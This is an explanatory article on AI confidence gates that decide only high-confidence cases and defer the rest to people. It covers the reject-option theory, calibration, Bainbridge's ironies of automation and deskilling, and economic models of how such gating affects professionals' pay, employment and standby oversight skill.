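# What happens to professional work and human oversight when AI takes only the cases it is sure of

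## How a confidence gate divides work between AI and people

A confidence gate is a rule that lets an artificial intelligence (AI) system decide a case alone when its confidence passes a set level, and sends the other cases to a person. For example, a system that reads chest X-rays might report a clearly normal film on its own and leave the doubtful ones to a radiologist. The same rule can sort insurance claims, online comments or any other work made up of many separate cases. The gate is attractive because scarce experts spend less time on cases that do not need them. But the experts also get fewer cases and a different mix of them, and their employers may still count on them to catch the AI's mistakes or take over when it fails.

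### Scores, thresholds and the reject option

A gated AI attaches a confidence score to each answer, usually a number from 0 to 1 giving the probability that the answer is right. If the score reaches a set threshold, the AI decides the case alone. The share of all cases it decides this way is called coverage. The AI hands the remaining cases to people, which is called deferral, and may or may not include its own estimate.

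Engineers worked out the basic logic long before modern AI. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most of it to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to answer. The field calls declining to answer the "reject option". The 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives the best rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate.

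Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and passing the case to a person carries a loss of c. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, answering carries an average loss of 1 − p, so the machine should answer when p is above the threshold 1 − c. For a yes-or-no question, the rule becomes two cut-offs on the probability of "yes", as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). With c = 0.2, the machine answers "yes" when that probability is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and passes everything in between to a person.

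Setting the threshold therefore means judging how much worse a mistake is than passing the case to a person. If missing a disease is a hundred times as bad as a needless look by a doctor, c is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.99. Chow's rule treats c as fixed. But if the people who take the rejected cases slowly get worse at them, or if fewer people stay in the job, c comes to depend on how many cases the gate passes on. Much of the disagreement about gated work is about the size of this effect.

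Chow's rule also needs stated confidence to match actual accuracy, a property called calibration. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a score as calibrated if predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p, so 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different categories of answer.

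Recent models can be quite well calibrated. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses from a list of answers and gives each a probability. On a public leaderboard's test questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.0 percentage points. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold. Its last column is calculated from the others.

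| Threshold | Coverage | AI's accuracy on the cases it decides | AI's accuracy on the remaining cases, had it decided them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 100% | 81.5% | – |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 86.2% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 92.0% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 95.0% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 97.4% | 61% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the model decides a little over half of the questions and gets nearly all of those right. On the rest, its best guess would still have been right about six times in ten, so a person who receives one of these cases may find the guess useful but can't rely on it.

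In some kinds of work, the AI can decide far fewer cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested a gate that assigns hospital patients to care pathways, using records of 10,000 hospital stays. At a threshold of 0.8, the AI would have decided 3% of the cases, with 93% accuracy, so the gate would have barely changed anyone's job.

### An invented example: 1,000 chest X-rays

Hospitals have tried systems of this kind, but the numbers in this example are made up. A department receives 1,000 chest films, of which 300 are abnormal. The gate clears 280 normal films and wrongly clears 2 abnormal ones. A radiologist needs 1 minute to read a normal film and 4 minutes to read an abnormal one.

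| | All films | Cleared by the AI | Remaining for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 700 | 280 | 420 |
| Abnormal | 300 | 2 | 298 |
| Total | 1,000 | 282 | 718 |
| Share abnormal | 30% | 0.7% | 41.5% |
| Reading time | 1,900 min | 288 min | 1,612 min |
| Average per film | 1.9 min | 1.02 min | 2.25 min |

The gate removes 28% of the films but saves only 15% of the reading time, because the films it removes are quick to read. A manager who cut radiologists' hours by 28% would leave the department understaffed. The real saving is probably smaller than 15%, because the normal films that the AI clears are likely to be the most obviously normal, and a radiologist may well need less than a minute for each.

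If the department takes in enough extra films to keep the radiologist working 1,900 minutes, she reads about 846 films, 351 abnormal and 495 normal. She gets more practice with disease than before and much less with healthy chests. The effect on her skill is hard to predict, because recognising disease depends partly on knowing how much healthy people vary.

The AI was right on 99.3% of the films it cleared, but nobody reads those films, including the 2 it wrongly cleared. Reading them all would take 288 minutes, exactly the time the gate saved. Checking a random tenth would take about 29 minutes, but about four in five such samples would contain neither of the missed films.

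### Dividing by case and dividing by type of task

The X-ray gate divides work by case. The other common arrangement splits every case into subtasks and gives some of them to the AI. For example, the AI might measure the heart on every X-ray while the radiologist makes the diagnosis.

The effect on a radiologist depends on whether the AI takes whole cases or one step of every case, such as measurement, so evidence about one arrangement is weak evidence about the other. When the AI takes whole cases, she still performs every step, but on fewer and harder films. When it takes over measurement, she still sees every film and may notice an absurd measurement, but she stops practising measurement herself.

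Cases can also be divided between AI and people without a confidence score. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 online workers inspected an AI's judgements on social media comments and wrote keyword rules for when to trust it. The AI's flags were more precise with the rules than without them. The rules also helped when the AI had been trained on different data from the comments, but in that case the AI and rules together did no better than ordinary keyword filters without AI.

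### When the score is a poor guide

A threshold on the AI's confidence accounts for how likely the AI is to be wrong, but not for how likely a person is to be wrong on the same case. Suppose the AI has a 4% chance of misreading one film and radiologists have a 1% chance, while on a second film the AI's chance is 10% and radiologists' is 30%. A gate set at 0.95 leaves the first film to the AI, although radiologists read it better, and sends the second to a radiologist, although the AI reads it better.

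A system can also consider how likely the human expert is to be right when deciding which cases to automate. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes thresholding the AI's confidence as perhaps the simplest approach to deferral, and compares it with methods that also estimate the expert's chance of being right. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), researchers ranked images by the predicted human error minus the predicted machine error and automated from the top of the list. Ranking by the AI's uncertainty alone, as an ordinary confidence gate does, beat both full automation and all-human work, but ranking by both kinds of error did better still. Because an ordinary gate selects only on the AI's confidence, the cases it leaves to people are hard for the AI, but hard for people only to the extent that the two kinds of difficulty overlap. Experiments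 have measured this overlap.

Unfamiliar work is a worse problem. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the available information does not settle the answer or the model cannot capture the pattern, from novel cases, which are unlike the training data. Many common models learn only how to tell categories apart, not how unusual an input is, so they cannot reject a case for being novel. Such a model could give a film from a new type of scanner a confidence score of 0.97.

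Doku's experiments on predicting people's film ratings show a related failure. The system based its confidence score on how many past ratings it had. When the problem was too little data, dropping the least confident predictions almost always reduced the average error. When the problem was that time had passed, dropping the bottom 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than using no gate. Many old ratings gave a prediction a high confidence score, even though people's tastes may have changed since. Doku proves that raising the threshold is guaranteed not to hurt accuracy only if no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it. An organization can check this condition on past data, but the check has limited value when the problem is that the future differs from the past.

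Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration on particular kinds of task. Allahyar and colleagues report that one model had a calibration error of 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge questions, and that 0.72% of all its answers were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.95. A gate set at 0.95 would let those wrong answers through without human review.

### Bainbridge's argument

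The classic account of what automation leaves to people is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She argued that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not they suit a person.

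The operator is left with two duties, watching the machine and taking over from it. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both. Physical skills fade without use, so a once expert operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Yet the operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned on manual ones, and that later generations would lack those skills.

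Monitoring is also difficult for people. Vigilance studies had found that even motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If a computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". She also doubted the usual remedy of giving people and machines the tasks each does best, because it ignores how people maintain their skill and motivation, and she wrote that removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts more difficult.

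Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies of process control, and it applies only partly to a radiologist with 718 films to read. She noted that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of practice. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they rarely need an operator to step in. By that reasoning, a gate with 28% coverage should do little harm to human skill, while one with 98% coverage might do a great deal.

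### Lost skill, lost awareness and deference

Later writers use Bainbridge's name for several problems at once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses her paradox as de-skilling, but part of what it describes is a lack of the situational awareness that routine work provides. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines fading skill, fading awareness and uncritical acceptance of AI output into one argument that oversight wears down the overseer. These problems can occur together, but they have different causes, and a study of one can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.

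Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, and it takes months or years of disuse. Never-skilling is when a trainee never acquires the skill because the AI always did the work. Both can be detected by measuring how well people perform without AI. For deskilling, that result is compared with the same people's earlier performance, and for never-skilling, with the performance of trainees who learned without the AI. The obvious remedy is practice, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI should occasionally pass people work that it could have done itself.

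Even a fully skilled person can lose awareness of what a process is doing within an hour. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly does not have that time. Earlier practice does not help with this, but a good handover might. Lost awareness matters a lot for an aircraft or an AI agent halfway through a long job. It matters much less for separate X-rays, because a radiologist can read each one from scratch.

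People can defer to an AI even when they are still in practice and present for the work. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss what the aid fails to flag, and it can appear on a person's first day with a new tool. Bainbridge made a related observation, that operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time, but research on people following wrong advice mostly came later. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before forming their own, so whether a case passed to a person should include the AI's estimate needs careful thought. Experiments on bad advice cannot establish that anyone has lost a skill, because a doctor who accepts a bad suggestion may perform perfectly well without it.

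### What the evidence has to settle

A confidence gate could raise or lower professionals' pay and employment. It reduces their work per thousand cases, but cheaper service may bring in more cases. The cases left to them may require more expertise, or less if the AI has taken the expert part. Expertise here means the trained ability a task requires, which keeps people who lack it out of the job.

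A confidence gate raises the question of whether people who handle only the cases the AI leaves to them will keep their ability to work unaided, and whether juniors who start behind the gate will ever build it. An organization may want to preserve some of that ability for times when the AI fails or is given unfamiliar work, but someone has to pay for practice that produces nothing on an ordinary day.

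Oversight capacity is the ability of available people to detect and correct an AI's errors in time. Testing whether it declines as coverage rises requires a measure that accounts for false alarms as well as errors caught, since a reviewer who rejected every case would catch every error. Psychologists use the sensitivity index, d′, which measures how well a person or tool separates faulty cases from sound ones. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound cases at the same rate scores zero. Even a reviewer with a high score can't help a patient whose film the gate has already cleared, unless that reviewer has the time and a reason to look at it.

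## Economic theory of pay and employment when the easier work is automated

Economists have mostly modelled machines that take over whole tasks, not machines that take only the cases they are sure of. Their models give different predictions for the pay of workers who keep the rest of the job, largely because they use different assumptions about who can do the remaining work, how it fits with the automated part, and how much more of it customers will buy.

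### The task model

The usual starting point is the task model, which David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out in 2003 and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from 2018. In this model, production is a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose the share of income they earned from it, which economists call the displacement effect. But output per worker also rises, which pushes pay back up.

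Suppose workers receive all of a firm's income of 100, and automation then shifts a fifth of the income to the owners of the machines. If income grows to 110, the workers share 88 and are worse off. If it grows to 150, they share 120. Income has to pass 125 before they gain, and we can't tell from theory alone whether it will. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe automation in these models as "first-order bad, second-order okay". Workers fare worst when a machine is hardly better than the person it replaces, because that person loses the task and productivity barely rises. New tasks for people always help workers in these models.

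The effect on pay can also change as automation spreads. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models a whole economy on its way to full automation. In the model, workers at first receive nearly all the gains, but as machines take more tasks, total pay reaches a ceiling and then falls while output keeps growing. A pay rise in the early years of automation is therefore weak evidence about pay in later years.

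The task model counts the tasks a worker loses but does not account for how hard they were. Under this model, two occupations that lose the same amount of routine work should fare about equally well, but two kinds of American office clerk did not.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In 1980, both kinds of clerk did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson compared the number of clerks of each kind and their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, in 1980 and 2018.

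| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, conclude that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the inexpert part of clerks' work, and left them with difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left workers with counting and stocking. Whether a task is expert depends on the job, so proofreading is an inexpert task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant.

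The accounting clerks who remained did well, but the occupation's total hourly pay (the number of clerks times their hourly pay) was about 5% lower in 2018 than in 1980. For inventory clerks, the total more than doubled.

### Why losing easy tasks can raise pay

Autor and Thompson's model ranks expert tasks from 0 to 1 by the expertise they need. A worker can do any task at or below her own level and none above it. Each occupation combines expert tasks with generic ones that anybody can do, and everyone in the occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. To enter the occupation, a worker therefore needs enough expertise to do the hardest remaining task. Machines take over the tasks that need the least expertise first, then move up the ranking.

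Suppose the hardest task in an occupation ranks 0.6. As machines advance from 0.3 to 0.5, a worker still needs a level of 0.6 to enter, so the number of qualified people stays the same. Their pay rises. When the machines reach 0.6, only generic work is left. Anyone can do it, so employment jumps and pay immediately drops to that of other unskilled jobs. If automation continues, employment in the occupation slowly shrinks as workers move to occupations that lost their entry requirement more recently.

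It may seem odd that pay rises before that point, since the hardest task has not changed. The reason is that each qualified worker produces more while nobody new can enter. In the model, the wage is

w = (1 − α) × R / L,

where R is the occupation's revenue, α is the share of it that goes to machines and L is the number of workers. Automating easy tasks raises α, which by itself would lower the wage. But it also raises R, and L can't grow because no one else is qualified. For the wage to rise, R has to grow by more than enough to make up for the machines' share, as in the example where income had to pass 125. Autor and Thompson guarantee this by assuming that the machines are productive enough and that customers respond strongly to lower prices. Without those assumptions, pay could fall.

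Autor and Thompson's formal model does not explain why the number of accounting clerks fell. In the model, employment stays constant in an occupation that keeps some of its expert tasks, and declines only relative to occupations that have lost all of theirs. Their verbal explanation is that fewer people qualify for a job made up of harder work. That makes sense if some clerks used to do only filing, but the model requires every clerk to do every task. They acknowledge that more productive clerks may instead have met all the demand for bookkeeping. Professionals left with the cases AI is unsure of can ask for more money if their numbers fall because few people can do the remaining work, but probably not if their numbers fall because customers don't want any more of it.

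According to Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, a job's wage is the price of its most expert task (*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, 2026). If the market price of each level of expertise stays fixed, removing easier tasks does not change the wage. This is compatible with Autor and Thompson's result, because in their model automation changes the price of expertise. One hospital that installs a gate has little effect on what radiologists can earn elsewhere, so it has little reason to pay its own radiologists more. If every hospital installs one, the market price of their expertise may change.

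### When firms redraw the job

Autor and Thompson take the bundle of tasks in each occupation as given, whereas Gans lets firms choose it. Giving easy tasks to an expert uses expensive time, but giving them to a lower-paid worker means that worker must reconstruct what the expert already knew about the case. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a firm that combines two tasks in one job avoids a hand-off but pays for both skills, though the worker uses only one at a time.

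In Gans's model, automation tends to split a job when the machine connects to the rest of the work in a standard way, but it can widen the job when running the machine requires knowledge the worker already has. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) similarly distinguishes weak bundles, from which AI can remove one task and leave a narrower job, from bundles whose tasks depend on each other enough to stay together.

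Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies this to a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. Once AI starts to read images, the hospital could also make her responsible for overseeing the AI, or leave her with only the advice and give the oversight to a specialist. Her new salary might be determined by a skill that hardly affected her old one. In one case in Gans's model, protecting the expert's bundle of tasks preserves her job but eliminates the less expert job that included the automated task. A profession that defends its own work could eliminate junior jobs in this way.

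### The test on 303 occupations

To test their theory, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay, so they used vocabulary. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and mostly confined to one subject, as "elasticity" is to economics. They scored the official task descriptions of 303 US occupations on this measure, and matched descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

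When an occupation's average expertise rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations differ), its pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% lower employment. Separately, 10% more tasks went with about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment. Losing easy tasks therefore pushes an occupation's pay up by raising its average expertise and down by leaving it with fewer tasks. Both changes tend to reduce employment.

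These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore ran a second test, based on how much expertise each occupation's routine tasks required in 1977, before computers removed many of them. Pay moved as the theory predicts. The estimated effect on employment was close to zero (−0.016, standard error 0.040). It became large and clear (−0.164, standard error 0.041) only after they dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They point out that these occupations violate the model's assumption that every job keeps some work no machine can do. But nobody forecasting the effects of AI can be sure an occupation will meet that assumption, so the employment result deserves much less confidence than the pay result.

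The model is about an occupation's hardest task, but the test uses the average across its tasks, which rises when easy tasks disappear even if the hardest stays the same. Average pay can also rise because the worst-paid people left rather than because anyone got a raise, and Autor and Thompson could not confidently separate the two. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) offers a different reading of four decades of task data. Pay grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks became more like those of other occupations, and this partly explains the link between changing tasks and pay.

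Early evidence from the AI era supports the theory's predictions about pay more than its predictions about employment. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*. Offered wages rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of the job, though *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the rise as slight over two and a half years. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports that only automation that lowers the required expertise predicted stagnant wages and job loss. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts the weak wages, but it predicts that employment in those occupations will grow.

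### When the worker has more time for the rest

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds its model on the idea that a worker who loses some tasks can spend longer on the others. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory and refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a single seal, an O-ring, failed. If every step has to go right, a product's quality is better described by multiplying the quality of the steps than by adding it, since one very bad step spoils the rest.

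The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model term by term. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each is a constant a times the hours she spends on it. Her output is (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines do k of the tasks with quality θ, she divides her hours among the remaining n − k, and output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

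Suppose a consultant has 12 hours to write a report with four parts, and each hour adds one unit of quality, so a = 1. Working alone, she spends 3 hours on each part, and output is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If a machine does one part with quality 3, she spends 4 hours on each of the others, and output is 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192.

| Parts done by machine | Her hours on each remaining part | Output if machine quality is 3 | Output if machine quality is 2 |
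|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 81 | 81 |
| 1 | 4 | 192 | 128 |
| 2 | 6 | 324 | 144 |
| 3 | 12 | 324 | 96 |
| 4 | – | 81 | 16 |

A machine can raise output even if it does worse work than the worker, because it frees her time. The gain from automating one part of a job depends on how many other parts the firm automates. Suppose a better machine costs 120 units of output for each part. Automating one part adds only 111 units, so it isn't worth doing, but automating two adds 243 and costs 240. The firm will therefore automate both or neither, and a small change in the price of machines can lead to a sudden reorganisation of the job.

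The worker's income can rise because her remaining tasks have become more valuable. With the better machine doing three parts, replacing her on the fourth would cut output from 324 to 81. But her position may not last. The aleximas newsletter argues that a firm has the strongest reason to invest in automation when she has only one task left, because automating it saves her whole salary. Gans also considers the effect on pay harder to predict once full automation is a credible option.

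The very large gains in the table depend on the assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality, without limit, but a radiologist who looks at a film for four minutes does not see twice as much as in two. The multiplication also applies to the parts of one product, while the films of different patients are separate, and a mistake on one does not spoil the others. The model therefore fits an AI that measures the heart on every film better than a gate, which clears some of the films. A gate could still give the radiologist more time for each doubtful film, but only if the hospital doesn't fill that time with more films.

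### Routine problems and exceptions

Luis Garicano's 2000 model comes closer to describing AI that takes only the cases it is sure of, because it sorts problems by how much knowledge they need. Workers at the bottom of a firm solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, which keeps routine problems from using up experts' scarce time.

Suppose each junior gets 20 problems a day and passes 2 of them to an expert, who has time for 10. The expert can support five juniors, who together handle 100 problems. If an AI replaces the juniors and passes her only 1 problem in 100, she can support a system that handles 1,000. An hour of her time may then be worth far more, because her knowledge contributes to ten times as many problems. But a firm that receives 1,000 problems a day now needs one expert instead of ten experts and fifty juniors, so unless the number of problems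 grows, nine experts lose their jobs along with the juniors.

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs have extended this kind of model to AI. According to Autor and Thompson, the extended model implies, much as their own does, that one technology can both raise the value of more knowledgeable workers and lower the wages of less knowledgeable ones.

### Whether a gate takes the easier work

In Garicano's model, the exceptions are problems that need more knowledge, but the cases that a gate leaves to people do not necessarily need more. Applying Autor and Thompson's theory to the X-ray department means treating clear films and doubtful films as separate tasks and asking how much training each requires.

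If someone with less training could safely read the films that the AI clears, the gate resembles accounting software in that the remaining work is more expert on average. The theory then predicts higher pay and relatively fewer jobs. But recognising a healthy chest may take the same training as recognising a diseased one, in which case the gate only reduces the amount of work. In Autor and Thompson's data, occupations that lost tasks without a change in expertise tended to have lower employment and, less clearly, lower pay.

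A gate could also give the AI cases that are hard for people but easy for the AI, and leave people the ones they find easy. The result would resemble that of the inventory systems, with lower pay and more jobs. But in Autor and Thompson's model, the entry requirement disappears only when no expert tasks remain. If one remaining film in a hundred needs a fully trained radiologist, and nobody can tell in advance which one, the department needs a fully trained radiologist to read them all. A licensing rule would have the same effect. A gate therefore seems less likely to open a profession to less trained people than an AI that takes over the expert part of every case.

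Pay also depends, at least for a while, on how a professional charges. The models assume that pay follows the value of an hour's work, but some professionals receive a fixed fee for each case. In the invented X-ray department, the average film left for the radiologist takes 2.25 minutes, up from 1.9 before the gate. With the same fee per film, she would earn about 15% less per hour, even if the harder films were worth more to the patients.

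Autor and Thompson also hold each worker's expertise fixed, so they leave out any skill gained or lost through practice. In *Workflows and Automation*, those changes in skill are the reason workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do.

### What demand has to do

Employment rises only if the number of cases grows faster than the expert time per case falls. The aleximas newsletter gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day, then learn to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. If a lower price raises demand above a hundred a day, the firm hires more workers.

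Economists express this through the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%. The usual rule that employment rises if the elasticity is above 1 assumes that labour is the whole cost of the product. In the X-ray department, the gate saved 15% of the radiologist's reading time, so the number of incoming films must grow by 18% to keep her fully employed. If her time were the only cost, the price could fall by 15%, and sales would need to grow by a little over 1% for each 1% cut in price.

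A film also requires a scanner, a technician and a building. Suppose the radiologist's time makes up 30% of the cost and the AI is free. The price can then fall by only about 4.5%, and sales have to grow by about 4% for each 1% cut in price to preserve her hours. Patients whose insurer or government pays may not notice the lower price. Extra films would then have to come from shortening waiting lists or from doctors ordering more scans, and the department would need spare scanners and technicians to take them.

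The required growth in cases rises steeply as the gate saves more time. If the gate halves the expert's time per case, the number of cases has to double to keep employment constant. If it saves 90%, the number has to grow tenfold, but the price would fall by only 27% if the expert's time makes up 30% of the cost, as before.

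## Economic theory of why employers may let standby skill decline

Skill fades without practice, so an employer who gives work to an AI also affects how capable its staff will be in a few years. Standby skill is the unaided skill that an organization keeps for times when the AI fails or meets unfamiliar work. Several economists have modelled how much of it a rational employer would keep. The models use illustrative numbers, so they can show why standby skill might decline but not how fast.

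### Skill as a stock that drains

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat a team's skill at finding errors as a stock, a bit like water in a leaking tank. Some of it drains away each period, and practice and training add more:

K′ = qK + u,

where K is today's skill, q is the share that survives to the next period, u is what new practice and training add, and K′ is next period's skill. If 15% of skill disappears each period and practice adds 0.3 units, skill settles at 2 units, because 15% of 2 is 0.3. If practice is halved, skill eventually halves too.

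*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats experience as a stock that people maintain by working. Simulated practice can replace some real work, but for many high-stakes tasks, no amount of classroom education fully makes up for lost practice.

### Why a better checker makes skill less valuable

In Gan and Gan's model, a person and an automated checker look for the same kind of error, such as a fault in a piece of software. The model measures how well they do with the sensitivity index:

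d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Reviewers who flag 50% of faulty cases and 5% of sound ones have a d′ of z(50%) − z(5%) = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

If the person and the checker contribute independent evidence, the squares of their scores add up:

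d′² = baseline + K + G,

where the baseline is what people without special training could detect, K is the reviewers' trained skill and G is the checker's contribution. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, the baseline is 0.25, K is 2.46 and G is 6.25. The total is 8.96, so d′ is 2.993, and the reviewers catch 91.1% of errors with the checker's help.

Detection can't go above 100%, so extra evidence eventually adds very little. The table shows how much one more unit of human skill is worth with different checkers, calculated from the formula at a 5% false-alarm rate.

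| Checker | Detection with 1 unit of skill | Detection with 2 units of skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 points |
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 points |
| Strong (G = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

With the strong checker, the second unit of skill adds almost nothing on an ordinary day but 14 points on a day when the checker is down. The employer has to weigh the cost of maintaining that skill against how often the checker is down.

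The result does not hold in every case. If the organization tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3%, skill and a better checker can make each other more valuable, but only while they catch less than half of the errors. They can also make each other more valuable if interpreting the checker's output takes an expert. If the person and the checker tend to miss the same errors, their contributions don't simply add up.

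### A simulation with three checkers

Gan and Gan simulated an organization that bears all the harm from the errors it misses and minimizes the combined cost of that harm, practice and training. Its staff lose 15% of their skill each period. The checker is out of service a fifth of the time. A failure has a 3% chance of starting in any working period and lasts about eight periods on average. The detection rates in the table come from this simulation, not from measurements of real reviewers.

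| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization gives up routine practice and pays for only a little training. When the checker first fails after a long working spell, the organization's reviewers catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without special training would catch. They regain most of the lost skill within ten periods because the organization starts rebuilding it at once. But the simulation assumes that new training takes effect in the next period, and many professions take much longer to train people.

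### Why retraining can come too late

To show the effect of a delay, Gan and Gan give an example in which 10% of skill disappears each period and new training first counts four periods after the checker fails. Suppose the reviewers need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To have a level of 1 in the last of those four periods, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372. In general, if new training counts after L periods,

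starting skill = required skill ÷ qᴸ⁻¹.

With a delay of eight periods instead of four, the reviewers would have to start at 2.09, more than twice the level they need.

The calculation assumes that no trainees are about to qualify and that working without the checker restores no skill. A radiologist who goes back to reading every film practices all day, so she may need much less skill in reserve than the formula gives. The formula fits better when failures are short, or when people can't learn much from the work because nobody tells them which errors they missed.

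### When low standby skill is the cheapest choice

The simulated organization with the best checker bears the cost of every error it misses, so it is not being careless when it lets skill decline. If all three organizations start with the same skill, the average cost per period is 1.835 with the weakest checker and 0.701 with the best. Over a long run that includes failures, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Anyone who cares only about the total number of missed errors should prefer the best checker, even though it leaves staff out of practice.

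There are still reasons to insist on a minimum level of standby skill. Errors may be more common during failures, for example if a software change that disables the checker also introduces new faults. An organization that assumed a constant error rate would then keep too little skill. Many organizations also don't bear all the harm they cause. With the middle checker, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

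Gan and Gan calculate how much it would cost to require an organization to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever its checker fails. The requirement adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organizations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the organization's cost by about 15%. That seems modest if a failure could do serious harm, but the figure depends on the simulation's made-up costs.

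An organization may also have cheaper ways to get through a failure than keeping its staff in practice. It can postpone decisions until the checker works again, which is fine for many routine scans but not for emergencies. It can accept more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill. It can also keep a second checker. A backup no better than the weakest checker in Gan and Gan would raise detection from 21.5% to about 53% by their formula, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main one.

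### The augmentation trap

Standby skill may decline further when the person who decides how much to use AI is not the one who loses the skill. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a worker who uses AI for a share u of her work. Her skill gradually moves towards (1 − u) times her full potential, so if she uses AI for half of her work, she ends up with half of her potential skill. At the learning rate they use in most of their examples, the gap between her current skill and that level halves about every 2.3 years.

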